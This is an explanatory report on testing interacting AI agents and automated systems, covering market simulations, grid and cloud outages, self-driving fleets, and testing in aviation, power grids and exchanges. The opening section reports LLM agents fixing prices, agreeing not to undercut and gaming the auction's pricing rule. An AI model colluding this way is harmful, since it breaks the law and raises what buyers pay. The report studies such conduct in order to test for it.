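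Agents from every major developer fixed prices. Sellers proposed minimum prices, told one another not to undercut and took turns winning. Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the records and scored each agent's conduct for illegality from 0 to 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. It was 62% for o4-mini, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4. All 13 models date from July 2025 or earlier, so they are more than a year behind the best ones now available.

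The scores are o3's ratings of the agents' conduct and don't measure how much more buyers paid. o3 was also one of the models tested, and 51% of its own games scored 7 or higher. Each agent was told that it was only an "execution algorithm" and that another system handled risk checks, which may have made the agents less careful about the law.

Some of the deals exploited the auction's pricing rule, which set each trade at the midpoint between the matched bid and offer. In one game, Claude Opus 4 agreed with a buyer to ask for 40 while the buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. The extreme numbers helped the pair match ahead of their rivals while still trading at the price they wanted. According to the post, this pricing rule is unrealistic, so a real exchange might not offer the same opportunity.

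A developer could test an agent's willingness to fix prices by giving it a chat channel, seeing whether it proposes a minimum price, and then sending it a scripted proposal from a supposed rival. This would not require a full auction. Testers need live counterparts to find out whether other agents accept such a proposal, whether they stick to the agreement when undercutting would be profitable, and how far prices rise. Collusion over chat leaves written evidence, unlike the silent collusion in the pricing experiments.

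### Agents that buy for consumers

Sellers and websites can learn what influences shopping agents. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace simulates a market in which some agents buy for consumers and others sell for businesses. Buying agents in the simulation strongly favoured the first offer they received, according to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026). Responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality.

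A developer could test for this bias without a marketplace by showing one agent the same offers in a different order and seeing whether its choice changes. The ACES benchmark does something similar with product listings, and in its tests Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the page 77% of the time. But testing an agent in isolation doesn't show how sellers will respond. They have a reason to spend money on speed rather than quality if speed wins more sales.

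Affonso's own study simulated such responses. Six sellers offered products of different quality through a platform that ranked them, and the platform and sellers learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds. The platform could rank by quality or by how much sellers paid for prominence. Sellers could pay for a better position and could write descriptions designed to sway the agent. The buying agent was not a language model but a fixed formula, which scored each product as

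U = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias,

and was more likely to choose products with higher scores. Affonso based the bias on published tests of language models. First place alone added 1.30 to a product's score, whereas quality and price together separated the best product from the worst by only 0.05. Without badges or persuasive descriptions, the formula would choose the worst product in first place about 3.5 times as often as the best product in fourth.

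Affonso measured the harm as the fall in consumer surplus, here the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who learned | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ranking by quality) | 0.303 | none |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

If the effects of the platform's ranking and the sellers' descriptions added up, consumers would have lost 17.4%. They lost 37.1%, and Affonso attributes the extra 19.7 percentage points to the combination of the two. Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion" because the platform and the sellers occupy different positions in the market and don't need to make an agreement.

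The 19.7-point figure is less reliable than it looks. Under the paper's payoff formula, the platform's only income is a share of what the winning seller pays for prominence. When only the platform learned, the sellers paid nothing, so the platform earned nothing whatever it did and had no feedback to learn from. The 27.0% loss in that condition may therefore reflect arbitrary rankings. The 37.1% loss doesn't depend on this comparison, but it is based on the assumption that shoppers never leave a platform that serves them badly.

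Most of the extra harm came from a bias in the buying agent, which a developer could have found by testing that agent without simulated sellers. When Affonso replaced the agent with one that judged only quality and price, the extra harm fell from 19.7 points to 0.7. Human review helped less, since consumers still lost 15.1% when they overrode half of the agent's recommendations.

Simulating the whole market helped show when persuasive descriptions do harm. In an isolated test, an agent would probably lose marks for being swayed by them at all. But when the platform ranked products by quality, sellers' persuasion left consumers slightly better off. This may be because descriptions had more influence near the top of the page, where this ranking placed the best products. That seems likelier than Affonso's suggestion that better sellers could afford more persuasion, since persuasion cost nothing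 in the payoff formula. When the platform ranked purely by payment, the sellers' tactics cut consumer surplus by 69.2%.

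## What has gone wrong when automated systems interact in infrastructure?

The best-documented failures between automated systems in infrastructure involved conventional automation, meaning programs that follow fixed rules. The evidence on AI agents is newer and comes mainly from self-driving cars and simulated electricity markets. Accidents with conventional automation can show whether parts that each meet their specification still fail together, but not how often AI agents would do so.

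### Conventional automation: solar inverters in the Blue Cut fire

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current the grid uses. It also stops supplying power if the grid's voltage or frequency looks abnormal. North American grids run at 60 cycles per second (60 Hz).

On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in California's Cajon Pass reached a corridor of high-voltage lines. At 11:45 a.m. it short-circuited a 500-kilovolt line, and the line's protection cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds. Solar farms across a wide area nevertheless stopped supplying nearly 1,200 megawatts, according to the *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. The farms' inverters had reacted to the fault's effect on voltage, although the fault itself had not cut off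 any of the farms.

Inverters supplying about 700 megawatts miscalculated the grid's frequency. The short circuit distorted the voltage wave, and inverters that calculated the frequency almost instantly from that wave got a figure below 57 Hz, although the real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. The inverters' settings made them disconnect within 10 milliseconds of a reading that low and stay off for about five minutes.

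About 450 more megawatts paused because the voltage fell below 90% of normal, and took about two minutes to return to full output. Another 100 megawatts disconnected for reasons the manufacturers were still investigating when NERC published its report.

The inverters' manufacturers had reason to think their products met the specification. A table in NERC's standard had the words "instantaneous trip" next to 57 Hz, which manufacturers read as an order to disconnect. NERC's investigators wanted it to mean only that an inverter may disconnect. The standard also defined a range in which generators had to stay connected. Manufacturers thought inverters could pause within that range, and some grid-connection agreements explicitly permitted this. Solar owners also had to buy inverters with a safety certificate based on rules for small generators on local networks, and those rules conflicted with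 NERC's.

Testers could have found the frequency error without an interaction test. One inverter on a bench would have been enough, if they had known to feed it a recording of this kind of fault. When manufacturers later played recordings of the fault into their inverters, one model again calculated a frequency close to 57 Hz. The manufacturer agreed to a simple remedy, making its inverters wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency.

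The investigators simulated the western grid to estimate how many inverters could stop at once, which a bench test can't show. They found that one fault could push the voltage below the 90% threshold at inverters supplying about 7,200 megawatts, six times the loss during the fire. They concluded that inverters that pause should return to their previous output within five seconds. Otherwise, thousands of inverters pausing together could force the grid to cut off customers automatically.

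Grid operators found ten more events of this type by May 2017, three of them on the day of the fire. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four similar losses in 2024, the largest being 1,046 megawatts of solar and wind power. In all four, the protection equipment had cleared the original fault correctly.

### Conventional automation: the Iberian blackout

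On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and took 16 hours to restore supply, while Portugal lost 5,900 megawatts and took 12 hours. An expert panel of grid operators and regulators investigated, and ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, published the findings in its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

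The blackout was the first in Europe caused by too much voltage. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power.

Voltage had been unsteady since about 10:30 that morning. Operators then had to damp oscillations in the grid, which they did using a procedure agreed between Spain and France. The procedure reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. Operators had also disconnected shunt reactors while the voltage was low. Staff switched these by hand, which took time, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32.

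| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Wind and solar plants in Granada disconnect (355 MW) |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Solar and wind plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Generators disconnect at high voltage to avoid damage. When these generators disconnected, they also stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. This feedback loop was like the one between the two voltage controllers, except that each plant acted only once. The grid's automatic defences cut off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand, but losing customers leaves lines more lightly loaded, which raises the voltage.

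Some equipment did not meet its requirements. Spanish rules expected conventional power stations to absorb or supply a set amount of reactive power at least 75% of the time, and some fell short, although they may have had exemptions. Many plants' protection settings broke the rules or didn't suit the grid. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, yet the first transformer disconnected for excess voltage when that network was at 417.9 kilovolts, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

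Other equipment operated as required, but the requirements were inadequate. Many wind and solar plants had to keep reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. If such a plant cut its output by 30%, it also absorbed 30% less reactive power, even when the voltage was already too high. Industry associations said in a statement carried by Strategic Energy that the law at the time did not allow renewable plants to help control voltage. The associations had an interest in saying this, but Spain changed its procedure six weeks after the blackout to let renewable plants do so.

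For some plants, nobody knows whether the equipment worked properly. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not identify why certain generators disconnected, because their owners had no recordings of the fault. Many events also happened too close together for the panel to be sure of their order.

The blackout was therefore only partly a case of individually sound parts failing together. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes it to many interacting factors, including gaps in voltage control and differences in how regulation worked. Inspecting each plant's protection settings could have found some of these factors. But a plant that kept its fixed ratio would have passed any inspection for compliance with the rules, and its effect on the voltage depended on how many other plants were doing the same.

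### Conventional automation: the Amazon Web Services outage

Late on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service run by the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region, causing many other services there to fail. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to copies of one program that were updating the same records.

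The records belonged to DNS, the directory that turns an internet name into the numerical address a computer connects to. A program called the Planner regularly wrote a new list of addresses for the database. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, installed the latest list in DNS. They ran independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates would continue if one copy failed. The outage developed in four steps:

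1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use and began installing it, but then fell far behind.
2. Another Enactor installed a much newer list and started deleting very old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the newer list with its own.
4. The clean-up deleted that list because it was so old, leaving DNS with no addresses for the database.

Craig Howard, an engineer on the database team, explained the delay in a conference talk (automatic transcript published by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*). An Enactor needed a lock before it could change a record, and if another copy held the lock, it waited and tried again. Normally the copies failed to get the lock about equally often. This time the same copy failed several times in a row, and the waiting put it further behind than the team had ever considered.

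The Enactors then couldn't repair the damage. Each update saved a pointer to the previous list so that operators could undo a change, and the code failed when that list no longer existed. Staff had to restore the records by hand.

After the outage, Howard's team modeled the original design mathematically and found it correct, but the code had departed from it in small details over the years. The mistake was harmless as long as no copy fell far behind the others. Howard said that a unit test, which checks a small piece of code, might run a million times without producing the sequence that caused the failure. Running three copies together would not have been enough either, since they had been running together in production. Testers would have had to delay one of them on purpose.

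The database was reachable again after less than three hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14 because other automated systems failed while recovering. The software that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew a temporary claim on each one, and it needed the database for this. By the time the database returned, so many claims had lapsed that the renewals timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers, who had no established procedure for this, limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the software.

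New servers then started without working network connections because a backlog had delayed their settings. Automatic health checks wrongly marked healthy equipment as faulty and removed it from service, then put it back when the next check succeeded. This extra activity overloaded the health checks, and engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. AWS already tested its systems at large scale and has since added tests of how the server-management software recovers. A test that ends once the first fault is repaired would miss most of this outage.

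### AI agents: self-driving cars

Waymo's self-driving cars, which are AI agents, have failed in a way that is easy to miss when testing a single car. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and some of the cars stalled in the streets. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo said the power cut had caused a surge in these requests and a backlog in answering them.

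Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose staff can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receive 20. If a power cut raises the number to 150, the queue grows by 50 a minute. After 20 minutes, 1,000 cars are waiting, and a new request takes ten minutes to reach the front. Testing a single car at a dark junction would miss the problem, because that car would get its answer at once. Testers could find it by simulating a whole fleet, or by multiplying the number of cars by the rate of requests per car.

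On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driving or testing its autonomous cars on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 the week before. Another seemed to try to get past a traffic break, in which police hold back the cars behind them. Waymo had taken corrective action after similar construction-zone incidents in May, but that did not keep its cars out of the Route 101 closure.

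Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second such halt of the year.

A car that drives into a construction zone has misjudged its surroundings, and testing one car on a closed track with cones and signs could reveal the error. Three cars making the same mistake at the same closure suggests a correlated failure, as expected in a fleet with shared software. The traffic break is closer to an interaction failure because the car had to understand what the police wanted it to do, but a test driver in a patrol car could play the police.

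Waymo's crash record is much better than these incidents might suggest. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it is good evidence about everyday interaction because those miles included many encounters with other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

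The injury-crash record over 270 million miles is weaker evidence about rare events that affect the whole fleet. A citywide power cut counts as one event however many cars are on the road, so the record may include only a few such events. Injury-crash counts also leave out the harm done by a stalled car that blocks a street.

### AI agents: bidding in electricity markets

Power stations sell electricity by submitting offers to a market, often many times a day, and companies are experimenting with software that learns what to offer. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, August 2026) tested whether such software might learn to collude. The agents were programs that learned by trial and error, not language models.

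The simulated network had seven connection points, called buses, and four power stations, each with its own agent. In each round, the market operator accepted the cheapest combination of offers that the lines could carry. Customers used the same amount of electricity whatever it cost. Each agent saw its own sales, its own profit and the price at every bus, but not its rivals' offers.

The researchers used three levels of total demand (66, 85 and 96 megawatts) and three levels of difference between the stations' costs. They ran every combination with and without line limits, making 18 markets, and trained the agents for 100,000 rounds in each. Without line limits, prices generally ended modestly above the level they would reach if every station offered power at cost. With limits, they ended much higher, especially when demand was high and the stations' costs were similar.

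High prices in a network like this don't prove collusion. Suppose a town needs 50 megawatts and the lines into it can carry only 30. The local power station has to supply the other 20, so it can charge as much as the market's price cap allows without any help from its rivals. This is ordinary market power. To tell it apart from collusion, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou applied three tests to three of the markets:

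- They forced one agent to make whatever offer earned it the most in that round, to see whether the others would punish it and later relent.
- They retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no concern for future profit. If high prices depend on the threat of punishment, they should fall.
- They let the agents take turns making the offer that earned them the most at that moment. Under collusion, the first to do this should gain at first but end up earning less than before.

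In both low-demand markets, rivals punished the agent that deviated, and the turn-taking mostly left the agents worse off. In the medium-demand market, no rival punished the deviating agent and it kept its gain, so the researchers attributed the high prices there to market power.

The memory test is less convincing than the other two. The researchers had predicted that colluding agents would lower their offers when they lost their memory, but the offers did not consistently fall. They still counted the result as evidence of collusion in the low-demand markets, because the agents had stopped punishing one another. But an agent that can barely remember the last round has little basis for punishing anyone, so this adds little to the first test. The researchers had also picked these three markets partly because they looked suspicious, so finding signs of collusion in two of them does not show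 how common it would be. They describe their results as an "alarm bell", not as conclusive.

A regulator would need to know whether the problem was market power or punishment, because redesigning the agents might end the punishment but wouldn't give the town another power line. A developer can find market power by testing one agent against fixed offers from the other stations, but finding punishment requires testing it against rivals that react, as it did with the trading programs.

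Language models have also raised prices in a simulated electricity market. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026), ten households sold spare solar power to ten others in a daily auction, with copies of GPT-5-mini bidding for all twenty. The households could also trade with the power company, which bought electricity at 10 cents a unit and sold it at 20.

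Across 100 rounds, the auction price rose from about 14 cents a unit to 18 and was still rising at the end. Buyers' savings compared with the power company's price of 20 cents fell from 6 cents a unit to 2. The researchers explain that sellers kept asking for slightly more, and buyers kept accepting because any price below 20 cents saved them money. With a simpler learning program, the price settled at about 16.5 cents, although households often failed to trade during the first 40 rounds, while the program was still experimenting.

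Lotfi and colleagues compare these prices with an equilibrium of 15 cents, but that benchmark is debatable. Supply and demand were equal, so any price between 10 and 20 cents would have cleared the market. The agents moved most of the benefit from buyers to sellers without wasting electricity or reducing trade, so a developer who measured only how much power was traded would miss the shift.

### AI agents: operating grids and networks

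An agent that bids in an electricity market can raise prices, but it doesn't switch lines or control voltage. The market experiments are therefore weak evidence of how language-model agents would run a grid. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes hypothetical scenarios in which agents in a future smart grid follow one another's trades or develop their own ways of communicating, but it does not measure how likely these scenarios are. Wilden and Verdantix found that power companies still use AI mainly for advice, so there are few opportunities to observe agents in control.

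Howard's talk describes one small case from a real network, where AI again acted as an adviser. After the outage, the database team gave Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, the program's code and logs from three systems. It pointed to a failure at 6:49:33 (universal time), but the outage had begun at 6:48, so that failure was an effect of the outage, not its cause. The finding still narrowed the search, and engineers worked out the rest themselves.

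The team also used the assistant to compare the running code with the mathematical model of the design. The assistant found the differences that had led to the outage, along with others that were only simplifications in the model. Howard didn't say how many of each it found, so the assistant's accuracy is unknown. Engineers checked its findings before they turned the automation back on. That safeguard would be much harder to keep if an agent were changing the records itself.

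## How do aviation, power grids and stock exchanges test machines together?

Three industries already require tests of how automatic systems behave when connected to others. Aviation engineers simulate two aircraft that react to each other. Power companies connect real equipment to a simulated grid. Exchanges mostly check that a trading program can communicate with the exchange, and leave firms to find out how it behaves among rival programs.

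### Aviation: half a million simulated encounters

Airliners carry TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) as a last defence against mid-air collisions. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and estimates how soon each will be at its closest. If one is likely to pass too near within 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, TCAS tells the pilot to climb, descend or level off. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one pilot hears "climb" and the other "descend".

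In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) compared version 7.1 of TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system, with version 7.0 for the US aviation regulator. They drew 500,000 encounters from a statistical model of American air traffic, which their laboratory had built from nine months of radar data containing 393,077 real encounters. Each simulated encounter consists of two flight paths lasting about a minute. When a simulated pilot follows a TCAS instruction, that aircraft's path changes, and the other aircraft's TCAS has to respond to the change.

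Engineers count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The main result of the test is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near collision with the system / probability without it

Without TCAS, 0.30% of the American encounters would end in a near collision, or 3,000 per million. With version 7.1 and two pilots who follow its instructions, the risk ratio is 1.59%, which reduces the number to about 48 per million (3,000 × 0.0159).

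| Situation | Risk ratio, version 7.0 | Risk ratio, version 7.1 | Near collisions per million encounters, version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pilots follow TCAS | 1.61% | 1.59% | 48 |
| One pilot doesn't respond | 9.85% | 9.61% | 288 |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.45% | 12.29% | 369 |

The 48 near collisions can include some that TCAS caused by moving aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other. A low risk ratio means that TCAS prevents far more near collisions than it causes, but it may still cause some.

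When TCAS works properly, 500,000 randomly chosen encounters would contain only about 24 near collisions. Espindle and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which means simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and giving each one less weight. If a certain type appears ten times too often in the sample, each case counts as a tenth of an encounter. This works only if the testers know how often that type occurs in real traffic.

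A new version of a collision avoidance system must perform sufficiently better than the one it replaces, according to the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre's *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023). Testers also count how often it gives instructions and how often it changes them, because pilots may stop trusting a system that interrupts them without good reason. ACAS Xa, the intended successor to TCAS II, looks up its advice in large tables that a computer optimised in advance. Earlier studies found that it reduced the risk of a near collision by 16% to 24% when pilots followed it, and the number of instructions by about 60%, although it did worse than TCAS II in some situations.

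The results also depend on the traffic. American aircraft encountered each other about seven times as often per flight hour as European ones, but more of them were flying level, which makes collisions easier for TCAS to prevent. The same software therefore had a lower risk ratio in American traffic, even though near collisions were more frequent there.

### Pilots who do not respond

The simulated pilot normally reacts to the first instruction after 5 seconds and to any later one after 2.5 seconds. Real pilots are less reliable, and followed instructions to climb or descend only 62% of the time in 80,955 encounters near 20 large American airports. In a survey of 3,800 pilots, the estimated share of instructions not followed was much lower, at about 11%. The most common reason pilots gave for not following an instruction was that they could see the other aircraft.

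Testers usually represent this with two simulations, one in which both pilots respond and one in which one pilot never does. They then combine the results for a response rate R:

P = R × P(both respond) + (1 − R) × P(one doesn't respond)

With the risk ratios for version 7.1 and R = 0.62, this gives 0.62 × 1.59% + 0.38 × 9.61% = 4.6%. It leaves out encounters in which neither pilot responds, when TCAS might as well not be there and the risk ratio is 100%. If each pilot independently responds 62% of the time, neither does in 14% of encounters, and the overall risk ratio becomes

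0.384 × 1.59% + 0.471 × 9.61% + 0.144 × 100% = 19.6%.

This is probably too pessimistic, because a pilot who can see the other aircraft may avoid it without help. But how testers combine two correct simulations can change the result by a factor of four.

*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* tested a more realistic approach, in which sensor errors and pilots' reactions vary at random during each encounter. The conventional method often gave a lower estimate of the risk of near collision, and the gap was consistently larger for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II, possibly because an optimised system relies more on the assumptions used to optimise it. Pilots' failure to respond also added much more risk than the choice between the two systems.

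### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. Forty-three seconds before the collision, a controller who had noticed the conflict late told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's onboard collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

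The Boeing's crew followed TCAS immediately. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend and kept descending, according to David Learmount's account for FlightGlobal. The controller then repeated the instruction to descend, which may have confirmed their decision. They also didn't follow a later TCAS command to climb faster.

The two TCAS units had issued compatible instructions, but neither accounted for the controller's. Testing the units together would have revealed this conflict only if the test had included a controller. Simulating a pilot who ignores TCAS is also a milder test than simulating one who does the opposite on the orders of someone in authority.

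FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that international rules had been ambiguous about what a crew should do. The rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller disagrees, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The investigators criticised the Swiss air traffic control company Skyguide most widely, including for its controller training.

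TCAS also had a fault. It could reverse an instruction if an encounter was getting worse, for example by telling the Boeing to climb after all, but it sometimes failed to. European engineers had found this fault by simulation in early 2000, more than two years before the collision. Espindle and colleagues report that it probably also contributed to a near collision over Japan in January 2001. The response to the simulation was slow, and they were still evaluating the correction in 2009.

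The fault barely shows in the average risk ratio. Version 7.1, which included the correction and another change, reduced the ratio from 1.61% to 1.59% when both pilots responded. Anyone looking only at that average might have decided that the correction wasn't worth making. Testers need to search for particular ways of failing as well as measure the overall risk.

The other change came from real flights. Between 2001 and 2005, European monitors found that pilots who heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" surprisingly often changed speed in the wrong direction, for instance by climbing faster when they should have slowed their climb. Version 7.1 replaced the instruction with "Level off, level off". Tests with the standard simulated pilot could not have revealed the problem, because it always changes speed in the instructed direction.

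The American model is also limited to pairs of aircraft, so it misses cases where levelling off to avoid one aircraft might bring a plane closer to a third. Espindle and colleagues checked this separately by reconstructing encounters from radar data around Boston, and found no extra instructions involving third aircraft. They could reproduce only about a quarter of the real encounters they tried, so this check was much weaker than the main one.

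### Power grids: real equipment on a simulated grid

Grid operators rely mainly on computer models to predict which power stations would stay connected during a short circuit, because they can't short-circuit a national grid to find out. They supplement the models with tests of real equipment in a laboratory or at the plant.

Before a large solar farm connects, its owner gives the grid operator a model of the plant. The operator adds it to a model of the surrounding network and simulates faults, such as a short circuit or the loss of a line. The simulation records voltage, frequency and power at each moment. To pass, the plant must stay connected through the faults the rules cover, restore its output quickly and avoid setting off growing oscillations.

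The result depends on the plants nearby. Engineers often measure how firmly the grid holds its voltage by the short-circuit ratio, which is the power the grid could deliver into a short circuit at the connection point divided by the capacity of the plant. If the grid could deliver 1,500 megavolt-amperes and a solar farm has a capacity of 300 megawatts, the ratio is 5, which is comfortable. If three more farms of the same size connect at the same point, the ratio for all four is 1,500 / 1,200 = 1.25, and engineers usually consider anything below about 3 weak. Each farm could therefore pass a test that models it alone and still have trouble operating beside the others.

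The type of model matters too. Simpler models describe the size of the voltage wave but not its exact shape, which makes it practical to simulate a whole country. Detailed models calculate the wave itself, in steps of millionths of a second, but take much longer to run. The inverters that miscalculated the grid's frequency during the Blue Cut fire were reacting to a distorted wave, so a simpler model would not have reproduced the error. Manufacturers often supply detailed models as sealed programs, which let the operator run the plant's control software without seeing how it works.

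Ride-through tests check the real equipment. Engineers connect an inverter to a controllable power source and imitate a fault, for example by reducing the voltage to 20% of normal for 0.15 seconds. The inverter passes if it stays connected and recovers as the rules require. This is close to an isolated test, because the engineers set the voltage in advance and the inverter's response has little effect on it.

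Hardware-in-the-loop simulation connects real equipment to a simulated grid that responds to it. A computer simulates the grid in real time, and an amplifier applies the simulated voltage to a real inverter. Sensors measure the resulting current, and the computer uses it to update the grid, repeating the cycle many thousands of times a second. In a cheaper version, engineers connect only the inverter's control unit and simulate the rest. Either way, they can simulate faults that would be too dangerous to create on a real network, and the equipment runs its actual software instead of a model of it.

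The test equipment can itself create a failure. Suppose the simulated grid has a source voltage E and a resistance Z, and the real device has a resistance H. If the computer uses the current from the previous step, the voltage it applies is

Vₜ₊₁ = E − (Z/H) × Vₜ.

With E = 100 and Z/H = 0.5, the voltage goes 100, 50, 75, 62.5 and settles at the correct value of 66.7. With Z/H = 1.2, it goes 100, −20, 124, −48.8 and the swings keep growing, much as they did with the two voltage controllers. A real circuit with these resistances would settle at 45.5, so the growing swings come only from the delay in the test.

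Engineers can prevent this with filters or a different connection between the computer and the device, but these make the simulated grid less accurate. The difficulty is greatest when Z is large, meaning the grid is weak, which is also when inverters are most likely to cause problems. The other plants in the simulation are usually models, and the test provides little evidence about how a plant will behave if somebody later changes its settings. A compliance test also cannot find faults in the rules themselves, such as the fixed reactive-power ratios in the Iberian blackout.

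### Stock exchanges: checking the connection

Since 2018, European law has required firms to test trading algorithms before release. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) covers exchanges and similar trading venues, and its *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers the firms that trade on them. Together, they require three main kinds of test.

| Test | What the tester checks | What it can miss |
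|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Orders, cancellations and market data pass correctly between the algorithm and the exchange | How other traders respond |
| Disorderly trading | The algorithm doesn't create or worsen a disorderly market | Anything the firm's chosen method leaves out |
| Stress | Systems can handle unusually heavy traffic | Whether the trading strategy is causing the traffic |

In a conformance test, the firm has to use a test system that the exchange provides. The firm might send an order to buy 100 shares, change it to 80, cancel it and then break the connection to see what happens to its other orders. This is an interaction test because the exchange's matching software responds, but it is a limited one because that software applies the same rules to everyone and has no strategy.

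The selling program in the 2010 flash crash could have passed the test, because its orders could be valid and it could read the market's volume correctly while still selling at a reckless pace. Two programs that would drive prices up or down together could each pass, because the test doesn't require them to interact.

The rules on disorderly trading go further, requiring firms to certify that they have tested each algorithm to avoid contributing to disorderly conditions and to explain how they tested it. Exchanges must offer either a simulation as realistic as possible or "testing symbols", made-up securities that firms can trade for practice. Several firms could try their algorithms on the same testing symbol at once, but Regulation 2017/584 doesn't require them to. Firms may also use a different testing method, and the exchange doesn't have to check whether that method was adequate or what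 the results were.

The regulation doesn't require simulated traders to respond to the algorithm under test, so even a recording of a bad trading day might count as a realistic simulation.

Stress tests are more exact. Once a year, a trading firm must check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Exchanges must have capacity for twice their highest message rate of the previous five years. Passing shows that the computers can handle the load, but an algorithm that floods the market with bad orders could pass easily.

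Regulation 2017/589 adds safeguards that don't depend on predicting what rivals will do. Firms must run their main tests separately from their live trading systems. Before releasing an algorithm, they must limit its orders and holdings, as well as how many securities it trades and exchanges it uses. They must also be able to cancel all outstanding orders immediately.

In February 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, clarified when firms should retest their trading algorithms. Its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) advises retesting after any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour or risk, such as retraining a machine-learning component or replacing an outside supplier. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. Its examples don't include changes to other firms' algorithms, although these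 could affect an algorithm's results just as much.

The briefing notes that neither the EU's main law on financial markets nor Regulation 2017/589 specifically addresses AI. A firm is fully responsible for any algorithm it buys, which would include one built on another company's language model. An agent that only suggests trades is outside the rules if a person decides the details of the order and no algorithm helps to execute it. If the agent chooses the price, quantity or timing, the rules apply even when a trader approves each order. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's summary, adds that firms should consider the risks of trading signals from generative AI when setting automatic limits on orders.

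### What carries over to language-model agents

Aviation's method of comparison would work for many agents. Testers could run a supermarket's new pricing agent and its old one against the same simulated rivals, and compare what shoppers pay. They could repeat the test with a rival that never changes its price, one that follows the agent's price, and one that misreads it. For harms that can happen without the agent, testers could also calculate a risk ratio, as aviation does. If 4 in 1,000 simulated markets end in a price crash without a trading agent and 6 in 1,000 do with it, the risk ratio is 1.5, so the agent makes a crash more likely.

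Rival companies might be able to test their agents together without revealing how the agents work by using sealed models, as the power industry does. The direct equivalent of hardware-in-the-loop simulation is to run the actual agent, with its real tools and instructions, in a simulated market or control room. Testers would need to check the simulation for artificial delays, since two agents that appear to overreact to each other may only be receiving old information.

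Other parts depend on conditions that language-model agents don't meet. TCAS can give only a short list of instructions, all about vertical speed. A language-model agent with email and a web browser can do things its testers never thought of, and no fixed measure like 500 feet by 100 feet would capture every kind of harm. Restricting the agent's tools makes the problem easier, because an agent that can only enter a price between $4.50 and $5.50 is much closer to TCAS than one that can also write to the rival's manager.

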